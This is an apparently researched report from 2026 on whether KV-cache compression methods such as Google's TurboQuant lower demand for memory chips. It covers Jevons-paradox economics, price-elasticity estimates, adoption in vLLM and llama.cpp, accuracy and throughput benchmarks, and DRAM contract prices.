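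Memory was also in short supply. Nvidia designed its Vera processor for up to 1.5 TB of DRAM, but decided to halve the memory on the modules that combine Vera with its next AI processors because suppliers could not promise enough for 2027. If used only for caches, 1.5 TB would hold 34 caches of 43 GB each, and half that memory would hold 17. With 3.5-bit caches, the smaller memory would hold 79. Compression could thus make up for chips a customer could not buy, without leading the customer to cancel any orders. Lynx Equity Strategies made a broader version of this argument in March, telling clients that supply constraints would keep such methods from reducing demand for memory and flash for three to five years, TrendForce News reported.

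Peter Lee, who covers semiconductors for the bank Citi, disagreed with both sides about which chips would gain most. In Citi's *A Potential Solution for AI’s Memory Crunch?* (2026), a podcast recorded on 7 April, he named HBM and the DDR5 memory in servers. Like TrendForce, he relied on the Jevons paradox. He also expected compression to bring AI models to phones and laptops, with meaningful changes from 2028.

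A smaller cache could help small devices run language models. The 8-billion-weight Llama model needs about 4 GB with 4-bit weights, and *KV-LTM* puts its cache at 131,072 bytes per token. A text of 32,768 tokens adds 4.3 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for a phone with 8 GB of memory in total. At 3.5 bits it adds 0.9 GB, so the model and its cache together need about 5 GB. The phone could then run the model, though with little room for anything else. Phone makers might add memory to make such features comfortable to use, as Lee expects, but with compression they would need to add less.

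## Whether cheaper AI raises demand for memory

When each request needs less memory, sales of memory chips fall unless AI use grows enough to make up the difference. The server in the earlier example would need nearly five times as many users to stay full. Analysts who defended memory shares in March 2026 mostly expected use to grow enough, and several cited the Jevons paradox.

### Jevons on coal and iron

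The English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865), warned that coal would become more expensive in Britain and that British industry would suffer. Some of his contemporaries expected more efficient engines to prevent this. Monthly Review quotes their view that the useful work obtained from coal could grow many times over while consumption stayed level or fell. Jevons called such reasoning "wholly a confusion of ideas" and added, "The very contrary is the truth."

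He used the blast furnace to explain why. If a furnace burns less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. More furnaces open, iron gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, until the furnaces together burn more coal than before. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton to less than a third between 1830 and 1863 while their total coal use rose tenfold, so their output must have grown about thirtyfold or more.

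The Scottish figures fit the argument but don't prove it. Railways and steamships needed more and more iron in those years, so ironmakers might have burned more coal even with the old furnaces. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

Jevons also pointed out that an efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one, which offsets part of the saving in fuel. Cache compression mostly avoids this drawback, because an operator can add it to existing servers by changing the software.

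Economists distinguish the paradox from an ordinary rebound. Suppose a service needs half as much memory per request and its customers then make 30% more requests. Total memory falls by 35% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels 30% of the saving. For the paradox to occur, customers would have to more than double their requests. According to *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), if efficiency removes a fraction η of what each unit of use requires, use must grow by η/(1 − η) to cancel the saving. Going from 16 to 3.5 bits shrinks the cache by 78%, so the amount of text in caches would have to grow by 357% to cancel the saving.

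### When total memory rises

The outcome depends on how far the price of AI falls and how much more of it customers then use. Let m be the memory needed per unit of service, such as a conversation of a fixed length. If the price varies as m^θ, a 1% fall in m lowers the price by about θ per cent. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, a 1% fall in the price raises use by about ε per cent, so use varies as m^(−εθ). Total memory is the memory per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it varies as

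m × m^(−εθ) = m^(1 − εθ)

When m falls, this total rises only if the exponent is negative, that is, if εθ exceeds 1. The table shows two cases in which compression halves m and ε is 1.5.

| | θ = 0.4 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 24% lower | 50% lower |
| Use | 52% higher | 183% higher |
| Total memory | 24% lower | 41% higher |

Customers are equally sensitive to price whether θ is 0.4 or 1. At 0.4, the price falls modestly, and the resulting increase in use cancels about half of the memory saving. At 1, the price halves and use almost triples, so total demand for memory rises, which is the Jevons paradox.

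θ is close to 1 when memory limits how many users a server can hold. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to own and run and has room for ten users, so each user costs $2. If compression halves the memory per user, twenty fit and each costs $1. The operator has halved the cost per user of everything, including processors and electricity, although memory chips account for only part of the bill.

If arithmetic is the limit instead, the server still handles ten users and the freed memory goes unused. The operator then saves money only by ordering new machines with less memory, and a small percentage cut in memory lowers its costs by that percentage times memory's share of them. If memory made up 40% of the cost, θ would be about 0.4.

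All this assumes that operators pass their savings on to customers, which they do unevenly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that software improvements, many of them made by its GPT-5.6 Sol model, had cut its serving costs by 20% (Willison, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the company lowered the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, but did not lower Sol's. Competition evidently mattered more than the cost saving, since Axios described a fierce contest with Anthropic and pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Google, by contrast, scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December (Willison, 2026).

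Savings probably reach customers fastest when many companies sell the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, the prices of openly available models changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell. Developers of closed models tend to keep a model's price the same and later release a better model at a similar price. Their customers may therefore receive a saving as higher quality, which the formula doesn't capture.

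The formula also holds the price of memory chips constant. If compression reduced orders from AI companies, chips would become cheaper, and phone and laptop makers would probably buy more.

### How strongly customers respond to lower prices

Demirer and colleagues also estimated ε using data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell the same open model at different prices. They compared prices with daily token sales in 32,539 observations. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing only sellers of the same model gave 1.08. Also adjusting for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11.

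An elasticity of 1.11 would satisfy the condition only if θ were above 0.9. The estimate's 95% range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so even if θ were 1, halving the memory per unit could leave total memory demand anywhere from 20% lower to 45% higher.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than 1.11. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from rivals selling the same model, and total use hardly changes. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that their results count against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They left open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

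*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found a much weaker relationship between price and use. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison has the same flaw as the simple one by Demirer and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost almost 40 times as much per token as a small model from Alibaba and had far more use, but that doesn't mean developers prefer high prices.

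A sale in summer 2026 was closer to an experiment. OpenAI's Terra and Luna models were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI's own price cuts on 30 July brought the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose only 1.1-fold. These figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, so customers spent more in total on both models.

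OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the usage it sells, found that about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' share. Most of the large developers' volumes still rose during the sale, so their loss of share doesn't imply an equal loss of traffic. Some of the extra tokens may have come from customers who normally buy from OpenAI directly and moved to OpenRouter for the discount, or from customers who did work early that they would have done later. Use of Terra and Luna rose another 38% in the six days after the sale, when their prices were double the sale level. The models were only a few weeks old, and their growing popularity must also explain part of the increase during the sale.

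Data on company spending conflict from one month to the next. Flight (2026), in *Elastic Expectations*, a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, used figures from Ramp, which manages spending for more than 70,000 firms. In July, AI spending per employee rose by 49% among the top 1% of firms and by 9% at the median firm. A separate index of token prices fell by 40% between the end of June and mid-August. Because spending rose while prices fell, Flight tentatively concluded that ε was above 1.

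A month later, data from the same source suggested the opposite. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the top 1% of spenders had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Since the start of that month, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token had fallen by 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. If the top spenders paid 22–38% less per token, they bought 15–45% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.8. Neither month allows a reliable estimate, because the price and spending figures cover slightly different periods and customers were also switching to cheaper models.

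Estimates for cloud computing are no more consistent. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study. Both figures cover cloud computing in general, not just AI.

| Source | What it compares | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models on OpenRouter | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues, simple comparison | Open models and their sellers | 0.55 |
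| Demirer and colleagues, full comparison | Sellers of the same open model | 1.11 |
| OpenRouter's sale, Terra | Use before and during a 60% discount | about 1.9 |
| OpenRouter's sale, Luna | Use before and during a 90% discount | about 1.1 |
| Ramp's top spenders | Spending and prices in August 2026 | about 0.6–0.8 |
| Cloud computing | Rented computers, 2013 and later | 1.2 and about 0.5 |

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also reports an elasticity above 1 and presents it as confirmation of the paradox. But the figure comes from a simulation of a 50% price cut, so it reflects the model's assumptions and adds no evidence about real customers.

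The estimates that most support the paradox include customers who switched from one seller or model to another. Given all the data, the whole market's short-run elasticity is unlikely to be well above 1, but its long-run elasticity is still almost entirely unknown.

### Falling costs and growing use

Over several years, AI has become much cheaper while its use has grown enormously. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The fall is steepest just after a model first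 reaches a score and slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

At the average rate, the cost halves in a little over three months. A compression method that halved the cost of serving long texts would therefore equal about three months of ordinary progress. Any extra use it caused would be very hard to distinguish from the rest of the growth.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the prices of all models on sale and finds a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average listed price per token rose by about 7% a year. After adjusting for improvements in the models, the price fell by 40–59% a year, depending on the statistical method. Roodman and Bye instead track the cheapest model that can do a fixed task, and many customers don't use that model.

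OpenRouter's customers got much of the improvement through better models rather than lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price they paid changed little during 2025, staying close to $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 for output. Meanwhile, customers moved to much more capable models, and the typical token's model went from scoring 0.30 on an index of benchmarks to scoring 0.44. Total use grew rapidly even though the average token was no cheaper.

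This growth can't be used to estimate the price elasticity of demand for AI, because people would have used more AI as they learned about it even at constant prices, and newer models can do work that older ones could not do at any price. Lower prices may have caused most of the growth or very little of it.

Research on energy has the same problem. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), the workload of data centres grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20–70%, so the energy needed per unit of work must have fallen by 61–73%. This saved a lot of energy if the workload would have grown nearly as much without the efficiency gains. If it would have grown by less than 20%, the gains increased energy use, which is a Jevons paradox.

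Meta provides more direct evidence. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), the company found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses of AI. Meta can see why its own teams start new projects, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it doesn't establish how much electricity the company would have used without the gains.

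### Why analysts and SK Hynix expected growth

The JPMorgan desk that trades shares for the bank's clients cited the Jevons paradox within days of Google's post, in the note that Schussler reported. Whether the paradox occurs depends on ε and θ, and Schussler's report of the note includes no estimate of either.

TrendForce, which sells research on the memory market, expected cheaper inference to create substantial demand for processing long texts and for systems in which several AI agents work together. Both predictions are sensible. Memory often limits how many long conversations a server can hold, so θ is likely to be high. Agents can also work without a person reading every word, which leaves more room for use to increase.

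SK Hynix made a similar argument on its first-quarter earnings call. Song Chang-seok, its head of NAND marketing, said longer contexts and more simultaneous users "will ultimately require more memory", according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*.

Song sells memory, but his argument doesn't depend on his job. If texts became two and a half times as long and the number of simultaneous users doubled, caches would hold five times as much text, more than enough to offset compression from 16 to 3.5 bits. That much growth is plausible, given how quickly the maximum context length has risen. But the maximum is a poor guide to typical use, and some of the growth would have happened without compression. That part raises memory sales, but it isn't a rebound and doesn't replace the demand that compression removes.

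Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, argued that removing a bottleneck leads to more capable models, which in turn need more hardware. This differs from the usual Jevons argument because it doesn't require customers to make more requests. A developer can use the saved memory for a larger model, which pushes the memory needed per request back up. DeepSeek did something similar when it gave V4.1-Flash a much smaller cache and almost twice as many weights as V4-Flash. OpenRouter's customers also moved to better models instead of paying less, which supports Wang's argument. The argument is weaker as a claim about TurboQuant, because developers would probably have built larger models anyway for many other reasons.

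Morgan Stanley was more cautious. Bradshaw and Steer reported that its analysts called the implications for memory and computing "neutral near term" because they expected lower costs to increase overall demand. A neutral effect means εθ is about 1. The best estimate from OpenRouter's data would give roughly that result if operators passed on all their savings and memory were always the limiting factor, so the forecast is reasonable but somewhat optimistic for memory makers.

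Morgan Stanley analyst Shawn Kim wrote that TurboQuant "makes AI inference 8x faster while using 6x less memory". He applied Google's figures to the whole of inference, and so overstated both the threat to memory sales and the price cuts that were supposed to offset it. Morgan Stanley also trades shares and advises companies, but it would have had little reason to exaggerate the memory saving if it only wanted to promote memory shares.

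### Reasons demand could fall

Some uses of AI may already be close to saturation. A company that translates its manuals has a fixed number of them, so it won't translate more if the price halves. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation in late 2025. At that price, the cost of the model probably has little effect on how much people translate. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* similarly assumes that AI which assists workers increases activity by only 2–20%, because people have limited working hours.

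*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models remove such limits. A model can always use more tokens on a problem, so any saving from quantization is a reason to do more calculation. This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling on use, but it doesn't show that ε is above 1, because customers pay for extra tokens only while the answers improve enough to justify the cost.

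Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that, by the summer of 2026, rising bills were pushing companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models. These companies might use more AI if it became cheaper, which supports the case for growth in memory demand. But Roytburg describes firms that set cheaper models as the default for their employees, and the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Cheaper models are often smaller and need less memory for their weights, so customers can use more tokens without needing more chips.

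Operators may also keep the savings as profit. Morgan Stanley expected "more profitable AI deployment", and Kim thought TurboQuant would be good for the large cloud companies because it would improve the return on their investment. If operators don't lower their prices or improve their services, θ is zero and customers have no new reason to use more AI. Total memory then falls by the full saving.

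In Jevons's account, profits attract new furnaces, so the process need not end with profits. Something similar happened with open models in 2025, when the number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90. Closed models are harder to compete with, because a rival must first train one of similar quality. Their developers could therefore keep a saving as profit for longer, although they might spend it on new data centres, which would need memory.

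AI work could also move from data centres to devices people already own. Morgan Stanley expected compression to let some models that now need a cluster of servers run on local hardware, and thought this could help AI spread. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the leading models. If a laptop has enough spare memory, running a model on it requires no new chips and frees capacity in a data centre.

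Local AI could reduce memory sales while people run it on devices they already own, but increase them once manufacturers add memory to new devices and people buy those for local AI. Each phone needs its own copy of the model's weights, whereas a server's users share one. A thousand phones, each running an 8-billion-weight model in four-bit form, would hold 4,000 GB of weights in total, and most of that memory would be idle for most of the day.

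Compression may happen more than once, and the same formula applies to each round. If εθ stayed above 1, every round would raise total memory again. But both quantities are likely to fall over time. As caches shrink, more servers are limited by arithmetic rather than memory, which lowers θ. As customers find fewer new uses worth paying for, ε falls too. Early rounds of compression could therefore increase demand for memory, and later rounds could reduce it.

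## How far cache compression has been adopted

A compression method can reduce orders for memory only if operators use it. If few of them use TurboQuant, memory sales after March 2026 don't prove whether investors were right to fear it. Operators can turn on TurboQuant in open-source software, but it isn't the usual choice. Google hasn't disclosed whether its own services use it.

### What Google has disclosed

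In their blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni name the cache "in models like Gemini" as a major application and describe such techniques as critical for search, but they don't claim that either product uses TurboQuant. TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain* notes that Google published no rollout plan or timetable for its cloud customers.

The closest Google has come to claiming that it uses the method is a September 2026 talk at the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair by Nikhil Cherian, who manages the supply chain for its cloud infrastructure. According to SEMICON Taiwan's abstract, *Squeezing the Silicon*, the talk would show how Google is "deploying" a combination of hardware and software to deal with the memory shortage. The abstract lists TurboQuant among the technologies covered but names no product that runs it. It also describes going from 32 bits to 3 as a sixfold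 saving, although the ratio is almost 11. The abstract's sixfold and eightfold figures match those in the March blog post, so they probably come from there and not from measurements in Google's data centres.

Google has a reason to use TurboQuant. Cherian put memory at more than 75% of the hardware cost of an AI server, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). Google's researchers had finished the paper by April 2025. If Google was already using the method before the blog post, its memory orders reflected the saving before investors started selling.

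### What open-source developers added

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. Its developers added TurboQuant on 15 April 2026, according to PyPI's *turboquant plus vllm*, the page of a related add-on. By then, Micron's shares had already fallen and recovered.

vLLM's version differs from the one in Google's paper. According to vLLM's documentation, it rotates the keys with a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that a processor can compute quickly, and then rounds them to a codebook. The values get simple rounding to evenly spaced levels. The documentation credits this technique to HIGGS, a method for compressing weights, and to *Cache Me If You Must*, which first applied it to KV caches. Both are older than TurboQuant.

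Developers have also mostly dropped QJL, the step that uses one bit to correct the remaining error. In *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) tested it for the chip maker AMD on the 8-billion-weight Llama model with four-bit keys and values. Plain rounding scored 73.6%, higher than any version that used QJL on the keys. Some volunteers' code had made QJL look worse than it was by using the wrong kind of random matrix, but the right kind still didn't beat plain rounding. Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues cite similar findings by D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*.

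vLLM also reduces the saving by leaving a model's first two and last two layers uncompressed, since these are the most sensitive to rounding. *AnchorKV* (2026) mentions developers who did the same because they could not otherwise match the published results. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes a 62-layer model in which each key and value pair takes 512 bytes at 16 bits and 134 bytes after compression. With four layers left at 512 bytes, the average is 158 bytes, so the whole cache becomes 3.2 times smaller instead of 3.8.

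llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, has not adopted TurboQuant under that name. In early April a programmer called elusznik had an open proposal, *ggml : add CPU TurboQuant KV cache types (TBQ3_0 / TBQ4_0)*, to add three-bit and four-bit versions. According to Hugging Face's *gemma-4-31B-TurboQuant*, work on a TurboQuant proposal ended in June without a merge. But llama.cpp's developers had added a Hadamard rotation to their existing cache formats in April, which greatly improved quality at low bit widths. Its users therefore get one of TurboQuant's main ingredients without the rest.

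vLLM's *TurboQuant KV Cache Compression* describes another version, for Apple computers, built on MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips. This version makes caches 2.5 to 5 times smaller and is off by default. It rounds numbers in blocks, although Google promoted TurboQuant partly as a way to avoid the extra memory needed to store constants for each block.

Some models can't use the method. In June, Chakrabarti and colleagues listed multi-head latent attention as unsupported. DeepSeek designed it to shrink the cache, and Kimi K2.5 uses it too. Because these models' caches are already small, their operators lose little by going without the method.

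### Vector search

Google also promoted TurboQuant for vector search. Qdrant, a company that makes a vector search database, has a compression scheme based on TurboQuant, according to Mellor (2026) in *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression*.

A vector database represents each document as a list of numbers and finds the lists closest to a user's query. The lists for 100 million documents, each with 1,536 32-bit numbers, take up 614 GB. At four bits per number, they would take up 77 GB, which fits easily in one ordinary server. The memory needed grows with the number of documents, not with the length or number of conversations, and most of it is ordinary DRAM or flash. Qdrant's use of TurboQuant could therefore reduce some customers' need for those chips, but it isn't evidence that operators are compressing KV caches.

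### Accuracy on larger models

Chiang reported in *Korea's 'father of HBM' sees 1,000x AI memory surge* that South Korean academics and chip companies doubted in April that TurboQuant would be practical. Later tests partly supported their doubts.

The most thorough evaluation was *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, published in May by Kurtić, Goin and Marques of Red Hat AI. They ran five benchmarks on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights, far larger than the models in Google's paper. One benchmark tested retrieval from long conversations, and the others tested mathematics, science and programming, where a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. They compared vLLM's four TurboQuant settings with a 16-bit cache and with FP8, an eight-bit number format that recent AI processors can calculate with directly.

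The table gives their results for versions of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model from Alibaba. Throughput is the number of tokens the server processes per second for all users together.

| Cache | Retrieval score, up to 256,000 tokens | Reasoning, compared with 16 bits | Throughput, compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 45.8 | – | 100% |
| FP8 | 43.1 | over 98% of the score | about 100% |
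| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 43.0 | over 98% of the score | 80% |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 42.3 | 96% of the score | 73–80% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and 4-bit values | 33.5 | up to 20 points lower | 73–80% |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | 31.2 | up to 20 points lower | 73% |

The losses at four bits are modest, which broadly confirms that careful rounding can shrink a cache to about a quarter of its size. But the results contradict the blog post's claim that three bits cause no loss of accuracy. With a three-bit cache, the retrieval score fell by nearly a third, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, which are longer than any in Google's needle test. The largest model, MiniMax-M2.7, did better but still lost up to 8 points on hard mathematics and programming with three-bit keys. Kurtić and colleagues tested vLLM's version, the one most operators could install, which rounds values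 more simply than Google's original algorithm and leaves out QJL.

Chakrabarti and colleagues reached similar conclusions with three other models. MiniMax M2.5 was about as accurate with four-bit keys and values as with an eight-bit cache, but three-bit keys made it worse on long texts and long answers. Only 10 of Qwen3.5's 40 attention layers keep an ordinary cache, so it tolerated stronger compression, but compressing its cache also saves less memory. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) found TurboQuant less robust than a competing quantization method.

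### Speed and capacity

TurboQuant's speed was more disappointing than its accuracy. Google had advertised an eightfold speed-up for one step of the calculation, but in Red Hat's tests on H100s, every TurboQuant setting reduced throughput, by 20–27% for Qwen3-30B and 25–34% for the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3. Unlike FP8, TurboQuant requires the processor to convert the compressed numbers back to 16-bit before using them, and this took more time than the smaller cache saved.

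Measurements of the attention step itself show the same problem. *Read What Matters* (2026) timed a single layer with 8,192 stored tokens on an Nvidia A10G, a smaller and older processor. TurboQuant made the cache 3.8 times smaller and cut the data read from memory by a factor of 2.4, but the step took 0.154 milliseconds instead of 0.051. The test used only one short request, so there was little reading time to save.

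Compression helps most when a server runs out of memory. Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to Llama-3.3 running on four H100s. With a 16-bit cache, the slowest 1% of requests took about 17 seconds to return a first token, because requests had to queue for space. TurboQuant cut that to less than 3.5 seconds, and FP8 cut it to about 1.3 seconds even though its cache was larger than TurboQuant's.

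Better software can remove much of the slowdown. On AMD's processors, vLLM's original TurboQuant code reached only 32% of the throughput of a 16-bit cache. Chakrabarti and colleagues rewrote the code and reached 95% with prompts of 8,000 tokens. With 32,000-token prompts, their version was 15.8% faster than the 16-bit cache, but FP8 was 37.5% faster. Red Hat's speed results therefore partly reflect immature code, though FP8 remained faster after AMD's improvements.

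AMD also found a case in which four-bit caches clearly beat FP8. Its engineers simulated 100 long conversations with AI agents, 32 of them active at a time. The FP8 caches didn't fit in memory, so the server kept deleting them and processing the same text again. With FP8, the server found the cache it needed only 5.3% of the time. TurboQuant raised that to 67.7%, cut the typical wait for a first token from 13.9 seconds to 0.89, and increased total throughput by 63%.

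AMD sells the processors and chose a workload that suits the method, so most operators should expect smaller gains. But the server did more work with the same amount of HBM, which supports SK Hynix's forecast that operators will use the memory they free.

### Competing ways to save cache memory

TurboQuant's competitors include other four-bit methods, such as *UltraQuant* (2026), which is designed for agents that work with long texts. ReadKV, the method proposed in *Read What Matters*, keeps a cache half the original size but reads only part of it for each new token. It took 0.093 milliseconds in the A10G test, which was faster than TurboQuant but slower than an uncompressed cache.

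Other methods go below three bits per number by exploiting patterns in the data. *D-Quant* (2026) uses entropy coding, which gives common values shorter codes, and averages 2.26 bits, about a seventh of the usual 16. On one Nvidia H20 running Qwen3-8B with 8,000-token prompts, it raised output from 159.5 to 563.6 tokens per second because many more requests fitted in memory at once. This result comes from one small model, and each token required more calculation.

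Nvidia's KVTC, which Staniszewski and Łańcucki described in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025), works much like image compression. It uses sample data to find patterns that many cache entries share, assigns most of its bits to the parts that vary most, and then applies entropy coding. The server must decompress a cache before using it, so KVTC is best suited to caches stored until a user returns.

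Operators can also move idle caches to cheaper memory without compressing them. In November 2026, Google released TPU Sync, free software that moves caches between the HBM on its AI processors, ordinary DRAM and shared storage, according to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026). AMD does both, moving four-bit caches out of HBM so that there is less data to transfer.

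| Method | Cache size compared with 16 bits | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 in vLLM | 2 times smaller | Negligible |
| TurboQuant in vLLM, 4 bits | up to 3.4 times smaller | 1–4 points lower on most tests |
| llama.cpp's own 8-bit format | 2 times smaller | Almost none |
| llama.cpp's own 4-bit format | 4 times smaller | Text prediction about 7.6% worse, measured by perplexity |
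| UltraQuant, 4 bits | up to 4 times smaller | Within 2 points, except for one loss of 7 |
| ReadKV | 2 times smaller | Less than 1.8 points lower |
| KVTC | up to 20 times smaller | Little loss |
| Moving caches to DRAM or flash | Unchanged | None |

The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods reliably.

### Savings that operators already had

KIVI, the method Google used for comparison, and DeepSeek's six-bit cache for V2 both date from 2024. TechInformed notes that KIVI's developers reported serving up to four times as many requests at once and raising throughput 2.35 to 3.47 times. Operators rarely publish which cache format they use, but any that had already adopted FP8 had halved the cache's original memory use before investors heard of TurboQuant.

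Moving from FP8 to vLLM's four-bit TurboQuant makes a cache at most 1.7 times smaller (3.4/2), not six times. For the 11 long conversations on the Llama server described earlier, it reduces the memory for weights and caches from 377 GB to 280 GB. That saves 26%, compared with 60% for going from 16 bits to 3.5. The move would also usually slow answers, and Kurtić and colleagues recommend that most operators stay with FP8.

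## Memory prices, output and revenue after March 2026

As memory shares fell on 26 March, Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors wrote in a note that Schussler quoted that TurboQuant might make "little difference to demand given the extreme supply constraints". Customers already wanted more memory than chip makers could produce, so a method that saved memory would reduce unmet demand before it reduced sales. This argument did not depend on the Jevons paradox.

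### What a shortage protects

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of memory in a quarter, and buyers want 150 at the current price. If better software cuts everyone's needs by 20%, buyers want 120 units, and the factories still sell all 100. Sales fall only if the software cuts needs by more than a third.

The price is more exposed to compression. In a shortage, memory makers can keep raising the price until enough buyers drop out, and compression lowers the price at which that happens. The table assumes that demand falls by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in price.

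| | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Units buyers want at the starting price | 150 | 120 |
| Units the factories can make | 100 | 100 |
| Price at which buyers want only 100 units (start = 1) | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| Makers' revenue at that price | 225 | 144 |

The makers sell 100 units in both cases, but they earn 36% less revenue with compression. Jackson's argument therefore implies only that the quantity sold will hold up. Most of the makers' profits in early 2026 came from the price of memory, so an investor could have accepted the argument and still sold the shares.

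Such a loss would be hard to notice. Even with compression, the price in the example rises by 44% and the factories run at full capacity. Contract prices also change only about once a quarter, so they may take several quarters to reach either level and could rise equally fast along the way with or without compression.

Asked in October whether demand for HBM would last, SK Hynix's managers said that customers wanted "more than double that of what we can supply today", according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. If so, demand would have to fall by more than half before SK Hynix had any HBM left over. Some of that demand may be inflated, as with Micron's similar figure in March, but SK Hynix's long-term agreements require deposits, which discourage excessive orders.

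The same call included a real example of Jackson's argument. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, were replacing 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones. SK Hynix's managers said these customers wanted to build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory. With 120 layers of DRAM, SK Hynix can make ten 12-layer stacks or fifteen 8-layer stacks, and during the shortage it sells all 120 layers either way. If the shortage ended, thinner stacks would mean fewer layers sold.

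### Contract prices from quarter to quarter

On 31 March, a week after Google's blog post, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that second-quarter contract prices would rise 58–63% for conventional DRAM and 70–75% for NAND flash. The release does not mention TurboQuant. TrendForce saw no slowdown in orders for data-centre drives and expected cloud companies to accept higher prices and sign long-term agreements to secure their supply.

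The table combines TrendForce's price figures with its estimates of industry DRAM revenue. The first-quarter price change for conventional DRAM comes from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The third-quarter estimates and fourth-quarter forecasts come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM contract price | NAND flash contract price | DRAM revenue |
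|---|---|---|---|
| First | +93–98% (outcome) | +55–60% (early February forecast, later raised) | $97.0 billion (+81%) |
| Second | +58–63% (forecast) | +70–75% (forecast) | $154.7 billion (+59.5%) |
| Third | +13–18% (estimate) | +13–18% (estimate) | $192.6 billion (+24.5%) |
| Fourth | +10–15% (forecast) | +15–20% (forecast) | – |

The first-quarter outcome slightly exceeded TrendForce's already raised forecast of 90–95%. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue grew by 59.5% while the quantity shipped grew "only modestly", according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). If "modestly" means about 5%, the average price rose by about 52%. That is a little below the forecast for conventional DRAM, but the average also includes HBM, whose price seems to have risen less. If each quarter's change were in the middle of its range, conventional DRAM would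 cost about twice as much at the end of 2026 as in the first quarter, when Google publicised TurboQuant.

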